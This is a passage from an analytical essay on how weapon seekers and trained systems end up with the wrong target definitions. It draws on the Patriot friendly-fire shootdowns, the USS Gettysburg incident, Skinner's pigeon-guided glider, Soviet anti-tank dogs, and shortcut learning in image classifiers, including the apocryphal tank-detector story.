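The battery was operating "autonomously", in the sense that it was largely cut off from its headquarters. Its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, and it depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. With a fuller picture of the air traffic, the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft without a working IFF.

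Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that a Patriot operator has to authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, whereas in automatic mode the system fires unless the operator stops it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, traces both 2003 shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. The Ministry of Defence wrote that the crew launched the missile, but it did not say which mode the battery was in. In either mode, the crew saw the same symbol and had the same minute to decide.

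American investigators put more weight on the aircraft's failed IFF. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command said that this failure had caused the Patriot system to misidentify the Tornado, and found that the Patriot crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules for self-defence, but listed those rules among the causes because they were too weak to protect a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified.

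These explanations are compatible, because the classification required both a missile-like flight path and no IFF reply. Each investigation emphasised the condition that the other country controlled. The British recommendations were more balanced than this suggests. The head of RAF Strike Command asked for an IFF test with a control station after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

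### Two accounts of the F/A-18

Eleven days later, on 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The two accounts of the shootdown differ on where the error occurred.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports US Central Command's account. A Patriot battery detected White's aircraft, mistook it for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which recorded the aircraft's path as a missile track. Seconds later, another battery detected the aircraft and reached the same conclusion. The agreement made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real, and the command centre ordered two launches. Central Command did not explain why the operators had mistaken an aircraft for a faster missile.

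In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference had produced a false track of a ballistic missile where there was no object, and the radar had not classified the F/A-18 as anything. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders had told the batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that somebody would take a second look before a shot, but the batteries stayed in automatic mode. When the false track appeared, the officer in charge ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. The officer meant only to prepare, but because the system was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor was a PAC-3, which has its own seeker for the last part of the flight, and with no missile there, the seeker found the F/A-18.

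If Central Command was right, the aircraft satisfied the ground system's target definition, as the Tornado had. If Hawley was right, two target definitions failed, first when the ground system classified interference as a missile and then when the interceptor's seeker accepted an aircraft as its target. The standby order also failed to prevent the launch, because it relied on an officer remembering what "ready" would do in automatic mode.

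Neither account is clearly better. Central Command's is official, but it is a summary that leaves out the most important step. Hawley, who led the Army's study of the human factors in the shootdowns, describes the mechanism in much more detail, but he was writing 14 years later and gives no data for the false track. The two accounts are also hard to reconcile, because in one the command centre orders a launch and in the other the launch is an accident.

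In Central Command's account, one error looked like several pieces of evidence. Suppose that a battery wrongly reports a missile once in every 1,000 alarms. If two batteries make their mistakes independently, both will be wrong together only once in a million. But they have similar radars and software, and whatever fools one may well fool the other. If the second battery repeats the first one's mistake half of the time, they are wrong together once in 2,000. The second report has then only halved the chance of error, although the operators may feel that it has almost removed it. (These rates are invented.)

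### Forty thousand friendly flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles in the war. Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. In the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile.

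An invented example with similar numbers shows why this ratio matters. Suppose that there are 40,000 friendly flights and 10 hostile missiles. The defence system detects all 10 missiles, and wrongly accepts a friendly aircraft on only 1 flight in 10,000. The expected numbers of engagements are:

- Hostile missiles: 10 × 1 = 10
- Friendly aircraft: 40,000 × 1/10,000 = 4

Of the 14 objects that the system accepts, 4 are friendly, or about 29 per cent. A crew who have heard that the system is wrong once in 10,000 flights might take each alarm as almost certain, when more than a quarter of alarms are false. The once-in-10,000 figure is the share of friendly flights that cause an alarm, not the share of alarms that come from friendly flights. Statisticians call confusing the two base-rate neglect, because it ignores how common each kind of object is.

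The same system would look almost perfect in a different war:

| Situation | Friendly flights | Hostile missiles | Friendly aircraft accepted | Friendly share of engagements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few missiles, busy sky | 40,000 | 10 | 4 | 29% |
| Heavy missile attack | 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| No friendly aircraft present | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% |

Only the mixture of objects changes between the rows, while S and the error rate stay the same. This is a distribution shift, like the one when lorries came into range of the imaginary anti-tank seeker.

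Testing would be unlikely to reveal the problem. If engineers flew 1,000 friendly aircraft past the system, they would have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no false acceptances. They would need about 30,000 flights to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about 1 in 20,000. Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements, 2 of them against friendly aircraft, or 18 per cent. The Defense Science Board points out that each aircraft could pass within view of many of the 60 or so Patriot batteries, so there were millions of chances for an error. The error rate per observation was therefore much lower than 1 in 20,000.

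IFF had a large effect on this rate. Suppose 1 friendly flight in 100 looks like a missile at some point, and 1 in 100 fails to answer an IFF question. If these are independent, 1 flight in 10,000 does both. If 1 flight in 10 fails to answer, the rate rises to 1 in 1,000, and the 4 friendly aircraft in the example become 40. The Defense Science Board wrote that Mode 4 had performed "very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had ever found the support to fix it.

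Tightening the criteria would also make the system miss more missiles. Suppose a narrower S cuts false acceptances to 1 in 100,000 but misses 1 missile in 10. The expected number of friendly aircraft accepted falls from 4 to 0.4, and one missile gets through. That is a good trade if the missile lands in the desert, but a terrible one if it carries a chemical warhead and hits a camp, which was a real concern in 2003. The Office of Technology Assessment made the same argument about friendly fire in general, that beyond a certain point stricter safeguards cause more losses to enemy fire than they prevent from friendly fire.

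The Defense Science Board preferred changes that avoided this trade-off. It wanted a repaired IFF, more operator control, better data links between air defence systems, and safe corridors for returning aircraft. The corridors would act as a gate. The data links mattered because, in the board's words, a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield.

The board also mentions a third incident, in which the crew of a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system and fired on it. In the other two, Patriot crews had mistaken friendly aircraft for missiles.

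### Rules from the edge of space

Part of the mismatch between Patriot and the war in Iraq was decades old. An engineer at the main contractor once told Hawley that the company had adapted the rules for automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s meant to shoot down Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft would have been flying at that altitude, and the Army was prepared to accept much higher risks in a nuclear war.

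Patriot operated at lower altitudes, among airliners, friendly jets and drones. Studies that Hawley took part in before the system entered service in 1984 indicated that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army at first instructed crews not to use it. During the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for an operator to manage each step. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war, but no shootdowns, and thinks the Army came away with too much confidence in the system.

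Hawley warned about this in a 1992 paper, and a member of the Army's investigating team later said the paper had predicted everything that happened in 2003. Hawley took part in the dispute he describes, and people tend to remember the warnings that came true. Still, the 1984 instructions suggest that the Army itself had once recognised the danger.

The ratio of friendly flights to missiles also affects the crews. In Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 1,400 sorties a day, while a ballistic missile appeared about once every three days. The general who ran the Army's air defence school described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Such a crew gets very little practice at telling a real missile from a false alarm, and nearly everything they see confirms that the system is working.

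After a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. No more Patriots were launched in that campaign, and by luck there were no more ballistic missiles to stop. The Army later changed its training so that crews learned to question the computer's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when the test departed from its script.

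### USS Gettysburg

On the night of 21 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two SM-2 missiles at two F/A-18F Super Hornets that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen, had been attacking the ships with drones and cruise missiles. The first SM-2 brought down one jet, whose crew ejected and survived. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other. *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), an Air Force Times article about the Navy's investigation, reports that the cruiser's crew had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

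TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that people aboard the cruiser had misidentified the first jet as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile before launch. The SM-2 is semi-active, so it follows whichever target the ship's radar illuminates. The aircrew first assumed the missile was heading for a drone, then saw it turn towards them. As far as anyone has reported, the seeker worked properly and followed the target the ship had illuminated. In Hawley's account of 2003, by contrast, the PAC-3's seeker found an aircraft that nobody had chosen as a target.

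The crew had misidentified the two jets partly by elimination. They believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed, and the ship's systems had labelled the jets "unknown" instead of "friendly". They also thought that IFF and Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, were working, but both had been failing for weeks. Link 16 had been down for about three hours earlier that evening, and the sailors on watch did not know that IFF was not working.

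The meaning of "unknown" depends heavily on how reliably IFF identifies friendly aircraft. Suppose, as an invented example, that nine friendly aircraft and one hostile missile are near the ship. If IFF labels 99 per cent of the friendly aircraft correctly, an average of only 0.09 of them will appear as unknown, and an unknown object will be hostile about 92 per cent of the time. If IFF labels only half of them correctly, an average of 4.5 will appear as unknown, and an unknown object will be hostile about 18 per cent of the time. The label on the screen is the same in both cases, so a crew who wrongly believe that IFF is working will treat weak evidence as a strong warning.

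The Tornado's crew had not known that their IFF had failed, and the ship's crew did not know that theirs had. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had followed the criteria and rules they were given, which the British board criticised. The Navy's investigators, by contrast, found that the captain's decision to shoot was "wrong when measured against the totality of information available", and he lost his command the following month.

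The captain had warnings. He had been surprised to learn that strike aircraft were being used to defend the ships, and had called his superiors about it. But his own team gave him poor information. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group and had not taken part in planning that day's attack on the Houthis. A helicopter landing had forced the crew to reduce the ship's radar coverage until shortly before the shots, and the radar aircraft overhead had a faulty radar. The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), emphasizes insufficient joint training and sailors' failure to challenge the mistake forcefully enough.

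The Navy found that software was part of the problem. Officers told reporters that the fault in how the combat system handled IFF affected other ships besides the Gettysburg, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting such faults across the fleet.

Forces elsewhere have since made similar mistakes. In early March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, and all six crew members survived (Mobility Engineering, *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury*). On 4 December 2026, the pilot of an American F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to Central Command's preliminary investigation (CBS News, *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). It is too early to tell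 whether a computer's criteria, an IFF failure or a crew's false belief caused either incident.

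## Animals trained to steer weapons

Engineers built the target definitions of all the seekers described so far into circuits, optics or software. In 1940 the American psychologist B. F. Skinner began trying to instil one by training pigeons to ride in the nose of a missile and steer it. He taught them what to steer towards by feeding them when they pecked at it. In *Pigeons in a Pelican*, his 1960 history of the work, Skinner called it "a crackpot idea" that later tests had vindicated. The United States never used the pigeons in combat, so nearly all the evidence comes from laboratory tests, and most of it from Skinner.

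### Pecks that steered a glider

In the first experiment, a harnessed pigeon drove the motors of a hoist by moving its head. Skinner's team pushed the hoist across a room towards a bull's-eye, and the bird learned to arrive in position to eat grain from its centre. A missile has to correct its course while the target is still far away and seems to move only slightly, but the pigeons responded poorly to such small movements and started steering dangerously late.

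The team therefore switched to projecting an image of the target through a lens onto a translucent screen, where the pigeon pecked at it. The trainers *reinforced* this pecking, meaning they rewarded it so that the bird would do it more. They gave only a few grains now and then, which taught the birds to keep pecking for minutes without food. *The Saga of the Bird-Brained Bombers*, an article from NIST, the US standards agency that developed the glider, reports 10,000 pecks in 45 minutes, or almost four a second.

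In June 1943 the government gave a contract to General Mills, the food company backing Skinner, to develop a homing device for a glide bomb called the Pelican. The company's engineers placed four air valves against the edges of the screen, and each peck jarred them open for a moment. When the bird pecked the centre, all four let in the same amount of air and the glider kept its course. If the image drifted to one side, even by a quarter of an inch, the bird's pecks followed it, and the valves on one side let in more air than those opposite. The difference in pressure sent a correction to the steering.

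### Teaching a target definition with grain

The Pelican's test target was a stirrup-shaped pattern that bulldozers had cut into sandy soil near the New Jersey coast, leaving white lines that stood out against brown and green plants. The team trained the birds on colour photographs of the target from various distances and angles. Team members also flew over the target and looked at its image in a portable viewer to check that the photographs matched what a pigeon would see. This guarded against one kind of distribution shift, a difference between the training photographs and the real view.

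They also trained the pigeons to ignore large patches that stood for clouds or bursting anti-aircraft shells. Skinner does not describe the method, but the trainers presumably gave no grain for pecks at a patch. This gave the pigeons a rejection rule, as the spokes did for early heat-seekers, but it is harder to tell what the pigeons had learned to ignore. They may have ignored any large patch, or only patches that looked like the ones in training. If the latter, a real cloud with a ragged edge could have misled them.

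Skinner planned to train some birds on a class of targets, such as ships at sea, and to train special squads on single targets that reconnaissance aircraft had photographed. A pigeon from the first group would presumably have steered towards a friendly or neutral ship as readily as towards an enemy one. The aircrew would have had to target the right ship by choosing where and when to release the glider, much as crews did with the Exocet.

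Training pigeons on a single target defined the target much more narrowly. One pigeon held the imaginary missile on a particular street intersection in an aerial map for five minutes, although the bird would have lost the target if it had paused for a second or two. But each new target required new photographs and more training, and the birds might have failed if the place looked different by the day of the attack.

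### Three birds and two ships

The Pelican's nose had room for three pigeons, each with its own lens and screen, and the glider followed their combined signal. Skinner called this a majority vote and considered it excellent protection against a bird that paused or strayed. If each bird is off target 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others, at least two are off target together 2.8 per cent of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³).

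With two ships in view, the three birds might choose different ones. Skinner's team later worked out a system that required at least two birds to agree and punished the third if it disagreed, after which it would switch to the majority's ship. Mirsky, in *Pigeons as Pilots?*, a 2008 book review, writes that birds pecking at the wrong target went hungry until they learned better. But with two ships, the system could treat a target as "wrong" only if it differed from the other two birds' choice, because it had no information about which ship the aircrew wanted to hit.

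The vote could even make matters worse. Suppose that an enemy warship is sailing near a larger neutral freighter, and each bird has a 70 per cent chance of choosing the larger ship. The chance that at least two choose the freighter is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or about 78 per cent. After the punishment all three birds agree every time, and more than three times in four they agree on the wrong ship. Voting reduces errors that the birds make independently but strengthens a preference that they share, and birds with the same training would probably share many preferences. (The percentages are invented.)

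### Working out what a pigeon has learned

American analysts could examine the torpedoes from U-505 and measure the difference in sound that moved the rudder. Skinner's team could not examine a bird's target definition, S, in this way. S was whatever the bird would peck at, including things that had never appeared in training. The team had a record of which pecks earned grain but no record of S, so they could find out what it included only by showing the bird new images and watching.

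For example, a pigeon that reliably pecks the New Jersey target might be following any of several rules:

| Test image | Rule: a stirrup shape | Rule: white lines on a darker ground | Rule: anything brighter than its surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training target | Pecks | Pecks | Pecks |
| Black stirrup on white sand | Pecks | Ignores | Ignores |
| Straight white road through grass | Ignores | Pecks | Pecks |
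| Small white roof in a field | Ignores | Ignores | Pecks |

No number of tests on the original target could tell these rules apart. The road and the black stirrup separate the first rule from the other two, and the roof separates the second from the third. Even after all four tests, the bird might be following a fourth rule that nobody had thought of. The same difficulty arises in experiments on goal misgeneralization in learned agents. Testing can also change the bird's behavior, because a pigeon that gets no grain for pecking a new image will eventually stop pecking it.

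Skinner's team ran tests of this kind, training birds on a figure and then showing them the same figure upside down, in other sizes and colours, and against other backgrounds. Skinner does not give the results, but the tests show that he recognised the problem. He considered pigeons' ability to respond to patterns the strongest argument for using them.

The government's scientists seem to have worried more about the steering. In Skinner's account, one of them calculated that the pigeons' signal would make the missile swing wildly and lose the target, although another had seen a simulator perform well under the birds' control. At the final hearing in early 1944, Skinner brought a pigeon in a box with an image of the New Jersey target projected on its window. The committee had the lid removed, and the pigeon kept pecking accurately even with light flooding the screen and a row of strange faces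 above it. When one scientist blocked the projector's beam, the pigeon stopped at once, then started again when the image returned.

That test showed that the pigeon was responding to the image rather than pecking out of habit, but it did not show which part of the image mattered. The committee was more amused than persuaded, and the project ended. According to NIST, the Navy instead chose a radar-guided version of the glide bomb, the Bat, which was used in combat in the Pacific late in the war.

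After the war, the Naval Research Laboratory revived the idea as ORCON, short for "organic control". Its researchers put a gold electrode on the pigeon's beak and a conducting layer on the screen, so that a single peck registered the target's position. They measured how often the birds hit and missed, studied how they generalized from one pattern to another, and had them track a ship in a film shot from an approaching aircraft. A single pigeon occasionally lost the target. Skinner thought that three or seven together would be about as reliable as the other parts of a guided missile of the time, but no one tested this in flight against a real target.

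### Gulls that followed any submarine

A trained target definition that is too wide can sometimes be useful. Skinner reports as hearsay that the British used gulls to find submarines in the English Channel during the First World War. In the story, British submarines released food as they passed through, and gulls learned to follow any submarine, British or German. Watchers on the shore could look for the flocks.

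The trainers had only British submarines to work with, but they wanted the gulls to find German ones. The scheme therefore depended on the gulls following both. The watchers could presumably rule out British submarines by checking where their own were.

The official record gives a different and less successful version. In *Captain William D. MacDougall, United States Naval Attaché in London*, MacDougall (1917) told US naval intelligence that British experiments had shown sea lions could accurately locate submarine sounds. An editors' note to the telegram also describes the gull proposals. Merchant ships would tow a dummy periscope that released food "like sausage-meat from a machine", so that gulls would swoop on the periscopes of real submarines. Two scientific advisers were keen to try it, but Rear Admiral Duff, who ran the Navy's anti-submarine division, feared it would cause many scares.

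The note contains no report of gulls learning to follow submarines, so Skinner may have heard an embellished account of a proposal. Duff's objection was sensible, because gulls that associated food with a stick moving through the water might also gather over a drifting spar, and spars were probably far more common than German periscopes.

### Dogs that ran under the wrong tanks

From 1941 the Red Army sent trained dogs carrying explosives under German tanks, where a lever on the dog's back set off the charge, killing the dog. *The Use of Combat Anti-Tank Dogs in the Red Army* (Szewczyk, 2026), a study of Soviet documents and German accounts, reports that the trainers kept the dogs hungry and fed them only underneath tanks or tracked tractors.

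In a popular story, the trainers used Soviet tanks with diesel engines, while German tanks ran on petrol. In battle, the story goes, the dogs ran towards the familiar smell and blew up Soviet tanks. People like this story, and a similar one about a neural network trained to detect tanks, because the dogs would have learned exactly what the training rewarded, and the trainers would have discovered only in battle that this was different from what they wanted.

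The best evidence for any such accident seems to be a passage that Szewczyk quotes from the German general Erhard Raus, whose troops met the dogs in October 1941. Raus wrote that, according to reports, dogs fleeing from German fire had several times "sought protection underneath Russian tanks, which promptly blew up". This account is second-hand, from an enemy officer, and it attributes the accidents to frightened dogs looking for shelter. Training may have taught them that the space under a tank was a good place to be, but a preference for diesel isn't needed to explain why dogs running away from German tanks ended up under Soviet ones.

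A Red Army document from around March 1943 is firmer evidence of the danger. In it, the army warned that the dogs threatened friendly armour and banned their use in joint operations with Soviet tanks. It also told dog units to cooperate closely with armoured units during an attack, so the ban may have been hard to follow. Like the T5's straight run, the ban was meant to protect the side that used the weapon. It shows that the Red Army took the risk seriously, but not how many tanks it had lost to the dogs, if any.

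Little evidence supports the diesel explanation. Szewczyk does not mention it. Tank Archives' *Let Slip the Dogs of War* (2014), a blog post, rejects it based on a Soviet report from July 1941. The report describes trials in 1939 and 1940 in which a dog blew up an MS-1, an obsolete tank with a petrol engine, and the blogger infers that the trainers used old petrol tanks in general. The MS-1's use does not establish this, because an army testing a live charge would naturally choose a tank it could spare. The report does not identify the tank used in its other trials, in which dogs with dummy charges dived under a moving tank every time.

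Combat accounts give another reason to doubt the smell theory. Hans von Luck, a German officer, remembered that in the summer of 1941 a friendly dog in an abandoned village crawled under an armoured vehicle and exploded. The German writer Paul Carell described dogs in May 1942 trying to get under vehicles and gun-limbers, the carts used to tow artillery. A limber has no engine, so if Carell was right, at least some dogs did not need the smell of fuel. The dogs' S seems to have been something like "a large object with space underneath". That included Soviet tanks, but also German half-tracks, which were acceptable targets for the Red Army.

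In the best-known Soviet report from 1941, written that October by a Captain Vinogradsky, the main problem was that most of the dogs returned at once and tried to jump into the Soviet trenches, causing six accidents. Others ran around the field looking for cover from the shelling. Perhaps four exploded near German tanks, but there was no proof of damage. The historian who published the report gave no archive reference, so it is hard to check. But it fits Szewczyk's conclusion that many dogs could not cope with explosions and battle noise, and it differs sharply from the perfect results with dummy charges before the war.

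According to Soviet statistics, the dogs destroyed 304 tanks. Szewczyk considers this figure too high, because the units counted other armoured vehicles as tanks and included vehicles that the handlers had destroyed with grenades and anti-tank rifles. The total is therefore a poor measure of how often a dog recognised and reached a tank.

The dogs' training could also wear off. According to the 1943 document, dogs generally stayed fit for combat for three or four weeks after sufficient training, and handlers were to send them under a moving vehicle at least twice a week. Skinner's pigeons, by contrast, struck the New Jersey target correctly after six years without practice, though in a quiet laboratory. In October 1943 the Red Army began retraining its anti-tank dogs to find mines, but some reportedly kept the habit of running under tanks until the end of the war.

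## Target recognition learned from images

Engineers can also train a computer program to recognise targets, much as Skinner trained his pigeons. They show the program photographs that people have labelled, and adjust it until its answers match the labels. The trained program, called a *classifier*, sorts what a camera records into categories such as "tank" and "not a tank". Engineers can copy a classifier exactly and read every number inside it, which nobody could do with a pigeon, but they cannot readily tell from those numbers what it has learned to look for. A classifier only assigns labels, unlike learned agents that choose whole sequences of actions, but it can still learn the wrong target definition.

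### From labelled photographs to a target definition

In older designs, engineers chose the features themselves. Rosenfeld (1962) described a way to find targets automatically on aerial photographs, using figures of given shapes and sizes and the texture of the image. Somebody had to decide which shapes and sizes counted, so anyone who read the design could predict many of its mistakes. A rule that accepts rectangles about seven metres long and three metres wide, for example, would accept a tank but also a shed of that size. (Later heat-seeking missiles used shape in a similar way to reject flares.)

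To build a classifier, people supply examples instead of a rule. The classifier turns the pixels of a photograph into a confidence between 0 and 1 for each label. A formula called the *loss* then measures how bad the answer was. A common choice is:

loss = −ln(confidence in the correct label)

If the photograph shows a tank, the loss is about 0.01 when the classifier gives "tank" a confidence of 0.99, and about 4.6 when it gives 0.01. The training program calculates how a small change to each of the classifier's internal numbers, or weights, would affect the average loss. It then changes the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats both steps many thousands of times.

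Finally, the engineers choose a confidence threshold, t. If f(m) is the classifier's confidence that the measurements m come from a tank, then the target definition is:

S = all measurements m for which f(m) ≥ t

People chose the photographs, labels, loss and threshold, but nobody wrote S. The labels record membership in the intended class, T, only for the training photographs. For any other photograph, the classifier's output depends on how its weights generalize from those examples. The loss above penalizes a missed tank and a wrongly accepted school bus equally, unless the engineers weight one error more heavily.

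A high threshold does not necessarily keep unfamiliar objects out of S. Many classifiers give each label on a fixed list a raw score, and convert the scores into confidences that add up to 1. Suppose the labels are tank, lorry and howitzer, and a photograph of a tank gets raw scores of 4, 1 and 1. The confidence in "tank" is:

e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹ + e¹) ≈ 0.91

A photograph of a combine harvester might get 0, −3 and −3. These scores are all lower, but the differences between them are the same, so the confidence in "tank" is again 0.91. This confidence means that the harvester looked more like a tank than like a lorry or a howitzer. That may be true, but it does not justify attacking the harvester.

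### When the background predicts the label

Suppose engineers have 100 photographs. The 50 with tanks come from a winter exercise and have snow in the background, and the 50 without tanks show the same fields in summer. A classifier could learn to look for snow or for gun barrels, which are visible in 45 of the 50 tank photographs. If it gives each answer a confidence of 0.99, the average loss is about 0.24 for gun barrels and 0.01 for snow, so training favours snow.

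| Photographs | Gun-barrel rule | Snow rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training set (tanks in snow, empty fields in summer) | 95% correct | 100% correct |
| New summer photographs, half with tanks | 95% correct | 50% correct, misses every tank |
| New winter photographs, half with tanks | 95% correct | 50% correct, accepts every empty field |

If the engineers held back some of the original photographs for a test, the snow rule would pass it perfectly, because those photographs have the same backgrounds as the others. Researchers call it *shortcut learning* when a classifier relies on a proxy feature that predicts the labels in training but has no lasting connection with the target. Viewpoint can become a shortcut too. If drones photographed the tanks from above and soldiers photographed the empty fields from the ground, the camera angle alone would separate the two groups.

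In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a classifier that distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, to see whether people would notice. When they showed participants which parts of each image had influenced the answer, almost all identified the snow as the problem, and their trust in the classifier dropped substantially. According to Gwern's essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, at least one later writer retold this as an accident. The experiment shows that a classifier can learn to rely on the background and that people can detect this, but not how often it happens by accident.

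Torralba and Efros measured a more ordinary version of the problem in 2011, using popular collections of photographs. They trained a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, to recognise cars in one collection and tested it on cars in another. Its score fell from 57 per cent to 36 per cent, although both collections contained everyday photographs and used the same label. A classifier could also identify which collection a photograph came from more often than chance, so each collection had a recognisable style.

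Gwern reads these results fairly optimistically. Performance did not fall close to zero for any pair of collections, so the classifiers had learned something real about cars. Later neural networks, trained on far more photographs, generally lost less performance on new images. Engineers also routinely vary the brightness, colour and position of their training photographs, which makes those features less useful as shortcuts. They can cover part of an image to see whether the network's answer changes. In 2017, Henderson and Rothe did this with a photograph of a tank. Covering the tank's treads affected a standard network's output, but covering the sky made little difference.

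These are good reasons to expect fewer crude failures, although varying the brightness of an image does not remove a snowy background. In a 2019 comparison that Gwern cites, an older classifier recognised horses by a copyright watermark on the photographs, while a neural network used the horse itself. But the same network may have recognised aeroplanes partly by the sky behind them. Such a network could do badly on parked aircraft seen from above, where no sky is visible.

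Military use is also harder than these tests because an enemy can choose the season, the background and the appearance of the vehicles to make recognition difficult, whereas people who photograph cars for a public collection are not trying to make the next collection difficult.

### The network that learned the weather

The best-known example of shortcut learning probably never happened. In the usual story, the US Army trained a neural network on photographs of forests, some with tanks hidden among the trees. The network did perfectly on photographs held back from training, but failed when the Pentagon tried it on a new set. Somebody then noticed that the tank photographs had been taken on a day with different weather from the rest, and the network had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones.

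Gwern collected dozens of versions of the tank story and found that almost every detail changes between them. In a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, critics of AI research, the tanks appeared on a sunny day. In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, put them on cloudy days and said he had never found an original source. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said in 2011 that somebody had developed two rolls of film differently, which left one set of pictures a little darker. In other versions, the network had to tell American tanks from Russian ones, or real tanks from plywood ones. In one statistics textbook, researchers hope to put the network into missiles that would choose their own targets. One person remembered hearing the story in 1984 with pigeons instead of the network.

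The versions also describe different technical mistakes. If the network fails on photographs held back from the original set, it has overfitted, meaning it has memorised its examples. If it passes that test but fails on photographs from another day, the cause is distribution shift. More photographs from the same day might reduce overfitting but would not help with distribution shift.

The earliest solid evidence of what happened concerns research at Philco-Ford in 1962 and 1963. Laveen Kanal recalled in 1991 that his team there had built a layered network to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. It worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, so the team could not publish the results. Kanal and a colleague, Randall, did publish a paper on the method in 1964, and neither the paper nor Kanal's recollection mentions a failure. An early project report describes a processing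 step that removed absolute brightness from the images, which would have made the famous mistake of relying on brightness difficult.

The other piece of evidence is an email from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, reproduced in *Machine learning and unintended consequences*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Fredkin wrote that the story "comes from me". About half a century earlier, he had heard a talk in Los Angeles about a network that could detect tanks in a picture. At the end, he said that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without on a cloudy day, and suggested that the network had merely learned to tell bright from dim.

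Fredkin did not say that anyone had checked. Gwern theorizes that people repeated the question until it was taken for a finding, and that Kanal's team could not correct the rumour because their results were secret. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that Fredkin was listening to Kanal's team, and he was remembering a meeting from 50 years before. Secrecy could also have hidden a real failure. But jefftk points out in *Detecting Tanks* that many people would have worked on such a project, and none has come forward to set the record straight. The early written versions also tend to call the story a legend or possibly apocryphal. Dreyfus called it a "legend" in the 1992 article but dropped the word from a book the same year.

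The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and failures involving AI, still lists the story as Incident 29, "Image Classification of Battle Tanks". The source attached to the database's *Report 422* is Gwern's essay arguing that the incident was a legend.

### Tyres on Russian bombers

In the autumn of 2023, satellite photographs showed car tyres covering the wings of Russian Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers at the Engels-2 air base, about 300 miles from Ukraine. Ukraine had attacked the base several times with long-range drones. It had also received Storm Shadow and SCALP-EG cruise missiles, which use infrared images to find their targets at the end of their flight. The tyres may have been an attempt to create an *adversarial object*, a physical object designed or altered to cause errors in a recognition system.

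A decoy adds a false target to S, whereas the tyres would have removed a real bomber from S. Russia seems to have tried both methods, since it also painted silhouettes of bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2.

The evidence for why Russia put tyres on its aircraft comes largely from one remark in 2024 by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command. She called the tyres a "sort of classic unclassified example" of how a small visual change can disrupt a model trained to find aircraft from above. With tyres on the wings, she said, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty" identifying the plane. *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*, an article in The War Zone (TWZ), says in its headline that the US military "confirms" this explanation.

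That is stronger than Moore's quoted remarks. She described a weakness in computer vision models but gave no test results or examples of a missile missing a bomber because of tyres. Some observers suggested that Russia meant the tyres as physical protection against drones, and the tyres could have served both purposes. The missiles' seekers may also work differently from the models Moore had in mind. The War Zone describes seekers that compare the images they capture with a stored library, and these may not respond to tyres as a trained classifier would.

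To show that the tyres protected aircraft, someone would need to compare attacks by the same weapon on covered and uncovered bombers, and know what each seeker had accepted as a target. The article has no such comparison. It reports that AI-driven targeting was starting to appear on the battlefield in Ukraine, but this is evidence only that the technology was in use. It reports even the type of seeker on the land-attack version of Ukraine's Neptune missile only as a claim. A maker's demonstration that a drone can recognise a vehicle would not settle the matter either, because the maker usually picks the vehicle and the background.

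An example with invented confidences shows why an opponent might use tyres and silhouettes together. Suppose a classifier gives an uncovered bomber a confidence of 0.95, a bomber covered with tyres 0.60 and a painted silhouette 0.70. With a threshold of 0.80, it accepts only the uncovered bomber. If the engineers lower the threshold to 0.55 to include the covered bomber, the classifier also accepts the silhouette. No threshold can accept the covered bomber and exclude the silhouette, because the silhouette has the higher confidence. The engineers would have to retrain the classifier or add another measurement, such as heat or height.

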